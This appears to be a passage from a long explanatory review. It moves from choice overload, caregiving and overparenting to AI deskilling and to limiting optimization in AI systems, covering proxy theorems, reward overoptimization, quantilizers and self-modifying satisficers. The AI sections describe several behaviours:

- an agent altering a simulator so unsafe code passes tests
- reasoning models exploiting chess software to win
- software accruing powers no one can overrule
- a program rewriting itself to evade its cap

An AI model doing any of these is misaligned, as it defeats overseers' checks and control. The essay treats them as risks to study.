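Later experiments often failed to find choice overload. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) pooled 50 experiments with about 5,000 participants and found an average effect of almost zero. The results varied widely, and larger menus did harm in some experiments and good in others. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) tried to explain the variation using 99 results from about 7,200 participants. They found that overload was more likely when the options were hard to compare, the task was difficult, or people didn't know what they wanted. Overload also depended on whether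 people had to choose or were only browsing.

The two meta-analyses are compatible, since an average effect of zero can result from harm under some conditions and benefit under others. Most of the experiments involved small purchases, such as chocolates or pens, so they provide little evidence about whether a lifetime of choosing makes people unhappy.

### Whether maximizing causes unhappiness

Nearly all the evidence about maximizers comes from comparing different people at a single time. Unhappy people may search longer because nothing they find pleases them, or an anxious temperament may make people both unhappy and reluctant to commit to a choice. Schwartz and colleagues said they couldn't determine the direction of causation from their survey.

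A few studies provide slightly better evidence. *Choosing to Be Happy?* (2016) used surveys of a large national sample in which older adults reported less maximizing than younger ones, and less maximizing was associated with better well-being two years later. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for demographic differences and bad life events. Measuring well-being later helps, but people who were already discontented at the first survey might well be discontented at the second, however they made choices.

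Ma and Roese (2014) tried to induce a maximizing mindset, in which people compare options and look for the best. People in this mindset felt more regret about the products they chose, were less satisfied with them, and were more likely to return or exchange them. This is better evidence of causation than a survey, but it concerns a temporary mindset and satisfaction with a product, not with life.

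Diab and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment with the opposite result. Some school leavers used a decision aid that made them consider the features of colleges carefully, and they were more satisfied with their final choices than a control group. Careful comparison may therefore help people when it has a clear structure and a stopping point. The harm in Ma and Roese's experiment may have come from pursuing a "best" that participants could not recognize.

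### Choosing for someone else

These studies mostly concern choices that people make for themselves, where the person who gets the better result also feels the regret. When a benefactor chooses for someone else, the benefactor feels the regret and the other person gets the result. Suppose the woman is looking for a physiotherapist for her neighbour. If she compares forty instead of booking the first good one, she may find a better one but spend the next month wondering about the others. The neighbour would get the better treatment without the doubts, because she never saw the list. If searching did raise the graduates' pay, that would be a reason for the woman to search harder.

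Her own feelings still count, because hours of searching and weeks of regret add to the burden that Weber's ratio compares with the good she does. Someone who agonizes over every kindness may also give up helping, and searching can hurt the neighbour if it delays her treatment. These are good reasons to use Simon's stopping rule, but not to book the worse of two equally convenient physiotherapists she has already compared. The satisficers in these studies stopped looking early or worried less about what they had missed, and nobody showed that they were happier because they had turned down something they knew to be better.

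If the woman hands the neighbour the list and asks her to choose, the neighbour can come to regret her choice. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of telephone customers, who couldn't blame themselves for bad service when there was only one company, but could once they were free to switch. A neighbour who picks badly from forty names may likewise blame herself. Chernev's results suggest that a short list would suit her if she is tired, has never had physiotherapy and doesn't know what to look for. If she already knows that she wants a female physiotherapist who makes home visits and speaks Polish, she may do better with all forty names.

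## Good-enough caregiving and the harms of too much help

When the woman compared forty physiotherapists, she bore most of the burden of the extra effort. But too much help can also harm the person who receives it. If she keeps doing all the shopping after her neighbour's hip has healed, the neighbour may never regain the strength or confidence to walk to the shops. Psychologists have mostly studied this problem in parents and children.

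### Winnicott's good-enough mother

Donald Winnicott, an English paediatrician and psychoanalyst, thought that a mother helps her child partly by failing to meet all his needs. In *Transitional Objects and Transitional Phenomena*, Winnicott (1958) described a "good enough mother", who need not be the child's own mother. She starts by adapting almost completely to her baby's needs, then adapts less and less as he becomes able to cope with frustration.

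At first the milk arrives just when the baby wants it, which gives him the illusion that his wanting produces it. Winnicott believed that a baby needs this illusion before he can form any relationship with the outside world. His mother then gradually disillusions him. When a feed is a little late, he cries, and then it comes. After many such delays he learns that frustration has a time limit, and he begins to remember past feeds and imagine the next one. He also discovers that his mother is real and separate from him, because she doesn't always do what he wants. Winnicott thought that if she kept meeting every need exactly, she would seem like magic to him and be "no better than an hallucination".

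Winnicott (1965), in *The maturational processes and the facilitating environment*, called this a "carefully graduated failure of adaptation". It doesn't excuse neglect, since a delay that teaches a one-year-old something could overwhelm a newborn. The right amount of help falls as the child grows, so no fixed level counts as enough. The income that people call sufficient, by contrast, tends to rise as they earn more.

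Winnicott illustrated his ideas with two brothers. Their mother breastfed the elder for seven months without giving him a bottle or a dummy, so he had nothing else to comfort him when she weaned him. He developed asthma, and as an adult he was still strongly attached to her. She gave the younger brother one bottle feed a day alongside the breast and weaned him easily at about four months. He comforted himself with the corner of a blanket, and grew up to have three healthy children.

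The story is weak evidence, because the mother had also been anxious and rather alone with her first baby, and the brothers may have had different temperaments. Winnicott offered such cases to remind readers of children they knew, not to prove his theory. In *Good-Enough Mother*, Johns reports that critics accuse Winnicott of idealizing mothers and blaming them when things go wrong. She answers that he didn't moralize, and that he traced a mother's difficulties to her own early relationships.

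### Mismatch and repair

The American psychologist Edward Tronick and his colleagues studied how well mothers and babies coordinate by recording their face-to-face play and comparing their expressions from moment to moment. A match is a moment when both show the same emotional state, such as interest or pleasure, and a mismatch is a moment when their states differ. A repair is a return from a mismatch to a match.

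Mismatches between mother and baby are common. In *Mutual positive engagement with mother*, the most common state during play was a cheerful mother with a neutral baby. *Rethinking Intrusiveness* describes Tronick's model, in which such mismatches are normal and the pair usually recovers. Each mismatch is a small stress, and recovering from it may teach the baby that stress passes and that he can help end it.

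The speed of repair seems to matter. *Disentangling the Dyadic Dance*, a systematic review, describes a study in which babies whose bodies regulated stress well repaired mismatches with their mothers about once every six seconds, compared with once every ten seconds for other babies. Depressed mothers and their babies also took longer to return to a positive match. But calm babies may be easier to re-engage, so the babies themselves could be causing these differences.

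*From Early Micro-Temporal Interaction Patterns to Child Cortisol Levels* cites a finding closer to Winnicott's claim. Babies were more likely to become securely attached when they and their mothers followed each other's behaviour moderately closely. Both very loose and very close coordination predicted insecurity. Very close coordination could itself be harmful, or could be a sign that an anxious pair are watching each other warily.

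### How much care a secure baby needs

A securely attached child uses a caregiver as a base from which to explore and turns to her for comfort when distressed. Researchers usually assess attachment security with the Strange Situation, a laboratory procedure in which a parent briefly leaves a one-year-old and comes back. In the 1960s Mary Ainsworth and her colleagues observed 26 Baltimore mothers at home for more than 70 hours each. They found a strong correlation (0.78) between security and the mother's sensitivity, meaning her ability to notice her baby's signals, read them correctly, and respond promptly and appropriately.

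Later studies found a much weaker relationship. De Wolff and van IJzendoorn (1997), in *Sensitivity and Attachment*, combined 66 studies of parenting and attachment, covering 4,176 children. In the 21 studies most like Ainsworth's, the correlation between sensitivity and attachment security was 0.24 after they corrected for measurement error. They illustrated this by dividing mothers into a more sensitive half and a less sensitive half. If half of all babies were secure, 62% of babies with more sensitive mothers would be secure, compared with 38% of babies with less sensitive mothers. They called sensitivity "an important but not exclusive" condition of security. Responding quickly or often, whether or not the response suited the baby, predicted security significantly less well than sensitivity did.

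More recent work has hardly changed the estimate. *Maternal and paternal sensitivity* (2024) put the correlation at 0.25 across 22,914 pairs of children and caregivers. In *Annual Research Review*, Nivison, Fearon and colleagues (2026) pooled earlier meta-analyses and reached the same figure. They found similar links with children's thinking and language, but the link with emotional and behavioural problems was only −0.07. In the commentary *Synthesizing five decades of research on sensitive caregiving*, Raby (2026) warned that these are associations, and that randomized trials of parenting programmes are a better test of cause. He added that such trials do show benefits for children, though nobody knows how long they last.

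These correlations show that many babies become secure without unusually sensitive mothers, but not that sensitivity stops helping at some level. A correlation of 0.25 could come from a benefit that levels off early or from a small benefit that continues at every level of sensitivity.

Susan Woodhouse and her colleagues came closer to testing for a sufficient level of care. In *Secure base provision* (2020), they followed 83 low-income mothers and their babies, who had been chosen for being especially irritable babies, from the age of four and a half months to a year. They recorded how often a crying baby ended up held against his mother's chest until he was fully calm, however long she took to pick him up, rather than rating each response. They also looked at whether she let him explore when he was content.

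White reports in *Secure Infant Attachment*, an account from Woodhouse's university, that babies tended to be securely attached if their mothers soothed them in this way at least half the time. About 71% of babies whose mothers scored higher on the new measure were secure, compared with about 30% of the others. Ainsworth's kind of sensitivity didn't significantly predict security in this group.

Getting it right half the time means that half of the crying episodes ended well, but what a mother did during the other half still mattered. Woodhouse said that a baby would be insecure if his mother frightened him even once while he cried, for example by growling at him. Babies were also insecure if their mothers were very intrusive, and keeping a baby within arm's length or constantly redirecting his play contributed to insecurity. So a mother could fall short on comfort quite often, but she could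 also do harm by interfering too much. The study included only 83 pairs, all of them poor and with irritable babies, so the 50% figure needs to be replicated elsewhere before anyone treats it as a threshold.

### Helicopter parents

Researchers who study overparenting, or "helicopter parenting", mostly ask about older children. *Associations Between Overparenting and Offspring's Mental Health* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines it as control, protection and involvement beyond what suits the child's age. Researchers typically measure it by asking students how far they agree, for example, that their mother would step in if they had trouble with a roommate.

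Early American studies had mixed results. In 2011 Terri LeMoyne and Tom Buchanan surveyed 317 students at one university and found that those with hovering parents reported lower well-being and were more likely to take medication for anxiety or depression. Holly Schiffrin and colleagues (2014) surveyed 297 students and found that those with hovering mothers reported more depression and were less satisfied with life, apparently because they felt less independent and less competent. But Karen Fingerman and colleagues (2012) found that grown children who received intense support from their parents were better adjusted and more satisfied with their lives than those who didn't.

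Hu and colleagues combined 44 studies with 21,607 participants.

| Outcome | Studies | Correlation with overparenting |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 32 | 0.20 |
| Anxiety | 34 | 0.16 |
| Life satisfaction | 13 | 0.09 |
| Subjective well-being | 3 | −0.01 (not significant) |

If we divide people into halves as De Wolff and van IJzendoorn did, a correlation of 0.20 means that 60% of the more overparented half are in the more depressed half, compared with 40% of the less overparented half. Overparented children were also slightly more satisfied with their lives, which is evidence against the idea that too much help simply makes people miserable.

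Culture explains part of this. The positive link with life satisfaction came from non-Western countries, where it was 0.15. In Western countries the link was negative or too small to detect. Hu and colleagues suggest that a Chinese or Korean student may take close involvement as a sign of love, while an American may resent it. *Perceived Helicopter Parenting and Korean Emerging Adults’ Psychological Adjustment* (Lee and Kang, 2018) examined affection and career pressure as possible consequences of such parenting. A Korean mother's involvement might make her son feel closer to her and more worried about his job prospects.

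The link with anxiety was stronger among young adults (0.18) than among adolescents (0.11). This fits Winnicott's view that caregivers should help less as children become more capable, although he was writing about babies and these studies provide almost no evidence about young children.

### Whether the help causes the harm

Four-fifths of the studies pooled by Hu and colleagues surveyed people only once, and most relied on the children's own accounts of their parents. A depressed student may remember her mother as more controlling than she was. She may also have needed more help to begin with, as when a mother rings every morning because her daughter has stopped going to lectures.

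Jennifer Hudson and colleagues (2009) watched mothers interact with other people's children, some of whom had anxiety disorders, and found that the mothers were more involved with the anxious children. A mother's involvement can therefore be a response to anxiety that she didn't cause.

Following the same people over time only partly shows whether overprotective parenting causes depression. *The longitudinal relationship between helicopter parenting and depressive symptoms among university students* surveyed 491 students on three occasions. Those with more overprotective parents were more depressed, and the pattern was consistent with such parenting leading students to exercise less and feel worse about their bodies, which in turn contributed to depression. But parents might still have been responding to problems that began before the first survey.

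Experiments give clearer evidence, at least about small effects. Julia Leonard and colleagues (2021) gave four- and five-year-olds a difficult puzzle. When an adult took over and solved it, the children gave up sooner on the next task than children whom the adult had taught or left to try. Taking over can therefore reduce a child's persistence for a few minutes, but researchers could not ethically assign children to twenty years of overparenting to test whether the effect accumulates.

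The definition of overparenting is also a problem. If it means more help than suits the child, then it is bad for children almost by definition, and the question is how much help is too much. Studies also disagree about what counts as overparenting. Vigdal and Brønnick (2022), in *A Systematic Review of “Helicopter Parenting” and Its Relationship With Anxiety*, found 38 studies by counting parental control and overprotection as forms of helicopter parenting. A father who forbids his son to see his friends and one who fills in his son's tax return might both score highly, although only the second is helping.

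There is good reason to believe that taking over a child's task can discourage the child, but the evidence that generous parents make their grown children depressed is much weaker.

### A wiser maximizer

Even if too much help does harm, a maximizer can say that the helper counted the wrong things, since help that leaves someone weaker does less good than the helper could have done. If independence is part of a good life, or leads to one, a maximizer will hold back for the same reasons as Winnicott's good-enough mother.

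Suppose each evening of help in a week gives the neighbour 6 points of comfort, but *h* evenings of help reduce her well-being by *h*² points because she gets less practice at looking after herself. The net benefit is 6*h* − *h*². A helper who counts only comfort will come all seven evenings and leave the neighbour 7 points worse off than she would be with no help. A maximizer who counts both effects will come three evenings, for a net benefit of 9.

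This reply succeeds against anyone who thinks overparenting refutes maximizing. The example goes wrong by using comfort as a proxy for the neighbour's well-being, when comfort is only part of it. The research also gives no reason to withhold benefits that leave a person's abilities intact, such as a concert ticket, which would not affect the neighbour's ability to walk.

The defender of a cap can answer that real helpers tend to make this mistake. They see the comfort at once, while the lost practice shows up months later, if at all. A rule of coming no more than three evenings would protect the neighbour from a helper who overlooks the loss. But the rule gives up some benefit if the loss is smaller than expected. If the loss is only *h*²/2, six evenings would bring a net benefit of 18, and three evenings only 13.5. Winnicott's mother doesn't have to guess the loss in advance, because she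 watches how well her child copes and adjusts her help, which a maximizer could also do.

Respect for the neighbour's wishes is a separate reason to limit help. She may insist on carrying her own shopping even though she would be better off, all things considered, if somebody carried it for her. A maximizer can count her frustration at being overruled, but must still overrule her if the benefit is large enough. Someone who thinks she has a right to run her own life will let her carry the bags. That right limits beneficence, but the neighbour sets the limit, and she might equally want more help than anyone thinks is enough.

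### Caregiving as a model for AI

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, proposed that developers give AI systems something like maternal instincts. He expects these systems to become more intelligent than people and doubts that people could keep them submissive. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He acknowledged that nobody yet knows how to build such an instinct.

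Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher, told the same conference that this was the wrong way to frame the problem, and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more sympathetic. He had long argued for building fixed guardrails into AI systems, and named empathy and obedience to people as two of them.

Hinton's proposal is about whether powerful systems would care what happens to people, not how much those systems should do for them. Maternal devotion doesn't settle that second question, since the mothers who wouldn't let their babies crawl out of reach were presumably devoted too. Winnicott's mother can also expect her child to need her less each year, whereas adults who rely on a system that is better than they are at everything may never come to need it less.

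Current assistants raise a more modest version of the problem. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils different kinds of help with mathematics. Compared with pupils who had no chatbot, those with an ordinary one did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. Another group's chatbot gave hints, designed with teachers' help, instead of answers. These pupils did 127% better in practice than those with no chatbot and about the same in the exam, so withholding answers prevented most of the harm but didn't make them better at mathematics.

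Experts may lose skills as well. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Before the centres introduced it, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, the rate in colonoscopies done without AI was 22.4%. The study wasn't randomized, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload might explain some of the fall.

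The evidence on emotional dependence is harder to interpret. Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks and found that those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it. But people who were already lonely may have used the chatbot more, so cause and effect may be reversed, as with anxious children and their mothers.

How people use an assistant probably matters as much as how often they use it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library they didn't know. Those who could use an AI assistant didn't finish significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for the others. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things generally learned more than those who let it write the code.

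## Whether limiting optimization prevents failures or delays them

A rule of three evenings a week protects the neighbour however keen her helper becomes, but limits on software can be less dependable. In the home-care example, picking the best-rated of four random visits worked well because helpers relied on sweets in only one visit in 50, so the four rarely included such a visit. If a cleverer program proposed sweets one time in five, the same limit of four would fail 59% of the time, because at least one proposal would include sweets and the program would pick it.

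### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy asked how much a designer must convey about her values before a very capable system can safely optimize without a limit. In their model, the designer gives the system a proxy that scores outcomes, regardless of the actions that led to them. The system learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score. The designer can't revise the proxy afterwards.

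Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines. One is a policy chosen without knowledge of the environment or the designer's values, such as a robot controlled by an untrained neural network. It would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The other is a highly capable robot that pursues a goal unrelated to the designer's. It could rearrange the whole world and would have no reason to preserve anything people value. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these baselines.

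Suppose a utility company rewards a coding agent for reducing outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent relaxes the limits, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Both scores look fine, but a huge blackout is now more likely. An agent that made random changes would probably have done little damage. The company can fix each fault it finds but can't list all possible faults in advance.

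The main theorem puts a minimum on the information about her values that a safe proxy must contain:

bits ≥ *d* ÷ *p*

Here *p* is the average chance that a capable system, if it tried, could bring about the outcome that is easiest to reach. The number *d* measures how far the safety threshold lies above the typical result of optimizing an unrelated goal. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins whose chances of heads equal those two levels. If the threshold is 0.5 and the unrelated goal typically yields 0.001, *d* is about 4 bits. If *p* is also one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte.

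Dividing by *p* accounts for the designer not knowing which outcomes will be possible. If each good outcome has only a one-in-a-million chance of being available, she needs to list about a million of them.

Half a megabyte is hardly prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues get prohibitive amounts by treating an outcome as the complete record of what a company's software will encounter. One record might take terabytes to specify, and the designer might need millions or billions of them. But *d* depends on how rare good outcomes are, not on how long they take to describe. If one record in a thousand were good, about ten bits would pick one out. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if good records are extremely rare or hard to reach. That is plausible, since most conceivable records are noise, but it is a further assumption.

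The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that a hot meal at noon is good would give the system no information about a hot meal at 12:05. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into known groups of equally good outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together.

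But there are often many ways to achieve the same kind of result. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being possible. At least one will be possible about 63% of the time, so the designer needs a list of one or two groups instead of a million. Real cases probably lie between these extremes. The theorems give a strong reason to distrust a fixed proxy when values don't generalize, but they leave open how much information human values would require.

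### Goldilocks' Law

The same paper contains a more hopeful result for systems under limited optimization pressure. The system starts from the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's values. It then maximizes its expected proxy score minus a penalty for moving away from those policies, like the penalty developers use for language models. The optimization pressure, λ, corresponds to 1/β in that penalty. In a result they call Goldilocks' Law, Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits the designer can convey, some proxy and some λ above zero give a better expected outcome than the starting policies. The only other condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in how good they turn out to be.

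A very small λ changes the true value by roughly λ times the covariance between the proxy and the true value across the starting policies. It therefore raises the true value if policies with higher proxy scores tend to be even slightly better. A larger λ may favour a policy whose proxy score is far too high, like the strange answer in the earlier language-model example.

Goldilocks' Law doesn't provide a way to find the right λ, or guarantee that the improvement is large enough to matter. It also doesn't cover every proxy a designer might have. She may therefore know that a good level of optimization pressure exists for some proxy and still choose a catastrophic level for the one she is using.

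Marklund and colleagues suggest that she could avoid relying on a fixed proxy by having the system keep learning her preferences as it works, asking about doubtful outcomes and accepting corrections. They also note that developers usually stop training early and then freeze the system, so it may not be explicitly maximizing anything once people use it. Whether it would still behave like a maximizer is an open question.

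### Trains and perfect outcomes

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues asked in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) how accurate an agent's values must be before unlimited optimization is safe. In their simplest model, developers release an agent if it disagrees with people about no more than a certain share of possible states of the world, and its power then grows without limit. The agent's values count as catastrophic if this growth leads to the worst state by people's standards no matter which method of optimization the agent uses.

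Their example is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches, one for each of two approaching trains.

| What the trains do | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent values three of the four states correctly, but a maximizer with these values will crash the trains. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state perfect (worth 1), a single error can always be catastrophic. An agent could value 999,999 of a million states correctly and still prefer the worst one.

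Guaranteeing a crash takes more errors if people do consider some states perfect. Suppose they assign a value of 1 to both trains going straight. An agent whose only mistake is to value the crash at 1 is now indifferent between that state and the crash, so it might never choose the crash. To be certain of a crash, it must also undervalue both trains going straight. In general, if people assign at least three different values, the number of errors needed is the number of perfect states plus one. If people also assigned 1 to the state in which only train 2 turns, the agent would have to be wrong about three of the four states.

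This favours goals that people can fully meet. If they want only to avoid a crash, three of the four states are perfect. An agent that wrongly counts the crash as perfect too and chooses at random will crash the trains a quarter of the time. With 999,999 perfect states and one such mistake, it would choose the bad state one time in a million. An agent that instead broke ties using some other preference, such as saving electricity, might choose the crash every time.

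In practice, few plans are certain to meet a goal, so the kitchen program could keep raising its probability of success without ever reaching 1. If it ranks plans by this probability, one overrated plan can mislead it. Treating every plan above 0.99 as equally good would restore the advantage, provided that the program chose among them at random and few of them were harmful.

Tolerating small errors in an agent's values creates another problem. If the developers' test ignores errors of up to 0.01, an agent can value every perfect state at 0.99 and the crash at 1, and the test will detect only the error about the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that, in a model where states vary continuously, catastrophic values can pass any test of this kind, however strict, because a very narrow spike in value at the worst state is enough.

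An agent whose objective includes everything people care about can still give some of it the wrong weight. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant agent whose objective includes both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction. With a fixed budget, it can buy good ingredients for a few meals or cheap ingredients for many. If it gives too much weight to the number of meals, it may sacrifice satisfaction entirely. An aspiration for each measure, such as 150 to 170 meals and an average rating between 4 and 4.5, would rule out that result, but it wouldn't correct an error in how the restaurant measured satisfaction.

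These proofs show that catastrophic values can pass a test, but they don't show that training is likely to produce such values. Cross and colleagues expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people. They say that estimating the risk would require knowing which values training tends to produce. They still recommend designs that limit optimization, such as quantilizers.

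The base distribution determines how much a quantilizer would help at the junction. If it gives all four states the same probability, a 0.5-quantilizer with the agent's values picks at random between the crash and sending both trains straight. It causes a crash half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for an agent that sets the switches at random. But if the base distribution comes from human signallers who cause a crash once in a million times, the quantilizer causes one at most twice in a million, even though its values are just as wrong.

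### Overoptimized reward models and heavy tails

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how optimization against a flawed score goes wrong. A reward model is a program that predicts how much people will like an answer. The researchers used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones on its ratings. As they optimized language models against the smaller reward models, the large model's ratings of their answers first rose and then fell.

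For best-of-n selection, the gain in the large model's rating roughly followed the formula

gain = *d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when *d* is 2, disappears when *d* is 4, and then becomes a loss. Halving β doubles both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs, but the gain still disappears at a distance of 8. A better reward model therefore postpones the failure without removing it. When the researchers used reinforcement learning instead, adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping early.

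More recent models also find ways around the intended task. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites tests in which researchers told reasoning models to beat a chess engine. When the models judged that they couldn't win legally, they often exploited flaws in the game's software.

How badly optimization fails depends on how often a score contains a very large error. Wealth has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than they are for height. If two people have an enormous combined fortune, one of them probably owns most of it, whereas two people with an unusually large combined height are probably both tall. When a score is the sum of an answer's quality and a heavy-tailed error, an extremely high score usually reflects an extreme error.

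Thomas Kwa and colleagues proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that a Kullback–Leibler penalty can't reliably stop a model from raising its score without giving better answers. Suppose the chance that an answer's score is too high by more than *t* is 1/*t*². The base model then has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of giving an answer with an error of about 1,000. Raising that chance to 1% adds 10 to the average score, at a divergence of about 0.08. Raising the chance of an answer with an error of a million to one in 100,000 also adds 10, at a divergence of only 0.00015. By using ever rarer answers with ever larger errors, a model can reach an enormous average score while staying very close to the base model.

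A quantilizer blocks this route because it limits each answer's probability. With *q* at 0.1, the one-in-a-million answer adds at most 0.01 to the average score. The quantilizer may still improve quality only a little, because many of its high scores will come from smaller errors.

Kwa and colleagues also found that optimization under the penalty can produce real improvements if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. The reward models they measured seemed to have light tails, though they warned that future ones might not. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) similarly prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that optimizing a measure can become counterproductive when its errors have long tails. But optimization can remain useful if very good outcomes have a heavier tail than the errors.

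Maier and colleagues argue that developers can't know which of these situations they are in, because they can't write down the true goal and compare it with the proxy. They consider harmful overoptimization a plausible default for general-purpose AI, and recommend stopping early enough to leave a safety margin. But developers can't tell how large that margin should be if they don't know when further optimization becomes harmful.

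In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Jeremy Gillen proposes that the designer estimate how reliable the proxy is and set *q* accordingly. Suppose checks on ordinary home-care visits show that the proxy overrates them by an average of 0.2 points, counting underrated visits as zero. A quantilizer will then overrate its chosen visits by at most 0.2 ÷ *q* on average. If the designer can tolerate an average of 1 point, she can set *q* at 0.2 without knowing where performance would peak.

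This works less well for rare disasters, because testers may never see one. If they check 1,000 random visits and find no disaster, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000 at the 95% confidence level, and a 0.1-quantilizer could raise that to 3%. To show with the same confidence that the quantilizer's rate was at most one in a million, testers would need about 30 million random visits without a disaster.

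### Ten quantilized steps

A system that quantilizes each choice in a series can end up with a very unusual combination of choices. Suppose software sets up a home-care service in ten steps. At each step, one human manager in ten would give the software some extra power, such as the power to hire staff or make payments without approval. Any one of these powers is harmless, but nobody can overrule software that has all ten.

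If the managers' decisions are independent, the software gets all ten powers with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in 10 billion. Suppose instead that each power raises the proxy score, and the software applies *q* = 0.1 separately at each step. Taking the power then makes up the entire top tenth of the options, so the software takes it every time. Each choice stays within the limit of ten times its normal probability, but the software is certain to get all ten powers. The bound for the whole course of action has weakened from 10 times its normal probability to 10¹⁰, or 10 billion, times.

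The designer could instead have the software rank complete ten-step plans and pick at random from the top tenth. The chance of getting all ten powers would then be at most one in a billion. But she would give up much of the benefit. Suppose that in another task, the score for each of ten independent steps follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| How the system uses *q* = 0.1 | Average total score | Largest increase in the probability of any whole plan |
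|---|---|---|
| Not at all; it copies people | 0 | None |
| Once, on the whole plan | 5.5 | 10 times |
| Afresh at each of ten steps | 17.5 | 10 billion times |

A system that quantilizes the whole plan mostly takes ordinary steps, because a plan with ten excellent steps is extremely rare. MIRI acknowledged a similar problem when it announced Taylor's paper, saying that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games.

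Choosing afresh at each step is safer when the harms at different steps add up. If the only danger on each visit is that a client falls, and one visit doesn't affect the next, the expected number of falls is at most ten times the human rate. The bound weakens so drastically only when harm comes from a combination of steps, as with the ten powers. A reader of *Explained Simply: Quantilizers*, an online introduction, warned that correlations between separately quantilized episodes can also combine into something worse.

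Risk can compound in the same way across successive versions of a system. Suppose a developer trains each new base model to copy the previous quantilizer's choices, then quantilizes again at *q* = 0.1. After six rounds, the upper limit on the probability of a disaster has risen from one in a million to 1.

### Which failures a cap avoids

A cap gives lasting protection against a rare disaster if it limits how much more likely the disaster can become, applies to the whole course of action, and uses a base distribution that doesn't change. The quantilizer at the railway junction can't crash trains more than twice as often as the human signallers, no matter how thoroughly it searches or how highly it scores a crash. A cap can't give that protection if crashes are already common in the base distribution.

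Caps on effort mostly postpone failure when systems keep improving, because a better system may find a flaw in the score within the same number of attempts or hours of training. Making a new choice at each step also delays a dangerous combination of choices but doesn't rule it out.

Even a fixed limit on the probability of a disaster can't rule one out if people use the system often enough. If the junction handles 1,000 pairs of trains a day, the signallers cause a crash about every 1,000 days, and the quantilizer might cause one every 500 days. A maximizer would crash the first pair. The delay gives engineers time to examine the agent's values and correct its rating of crashes, but this helps only if someone looks for the error before a crash reveals it.

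## Whether caps last once they are in place

The quantilizer at the railway junction stops limiting crashes if it rewrites its code so that it is no longer a quantilizer, or hands the switches to a program that maximizes. People's caps can lapse too. The woman who visits three evenings a week may persuade herself to add a fourth, and a home-care company may drop its limits because a rival without any is taking its clients.

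A cap is stable if it stays in force for as long as the reason for it holds, even when the agent could remove it. A stable cap can be temporary. Suppose a government halts risky research until tests show that it is safe enough. That cap is stable unless the government loses patience and lifts it early.

### Satisficers that turn into maximizers

Suppose a satisficing program plans home-care visits and accepts any plan with an expected rating of at least 4. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that such a program could meet its target by rewriting itself as a maximizer. A maximizer always takes the option with the highest expected score, while a satisficer sometimes takes a lower one, so

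E(score with a maximizer in charge) ≥ E(score with a satisficer in charge)

If the satisficer could reach 4, a maximizer could too, which makes the rewriting an acceptable plan.

The inequality implies only that the program may become a maximizer. Armstrong's warning also depends on the premise that it is easier for the program to rewrite itself than to carry out an ordinary plan. That could be true of a program that can edit its own code and faces a very complicated task, but it is less likely for one that already has a list of suitable visits.

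A reader of Armstrong's post described a case in which a satisficer has a reason to become a maximizer. Sally wants an expected total of 9 paperclips and enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those, he gives her 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected total before the toss is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. If she became a maximizer, she would hold out for the 10, raising her expected total to 9. But she could also reach 9 by committing in advance to refuse the first prize, leaving her other decisions unchanged. A satisficer that can choose a whole plan in advance therefore doesn't need to rewrite itself in this case.

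Armstrong allowed for an exception where others penalize maximizers. Suppose the program needs a 95% chance of success, has a 96% chance now, and would have a 99.9% chance if it rewrote itself as a maximizer. If its operators would catch the rewriting one time in five and switch the program off, rewriting itself would lower its chance to 0.8 × 99.9%, or about 80%. The program would then have a reason not to do it, as long as the operators are that vigilant.

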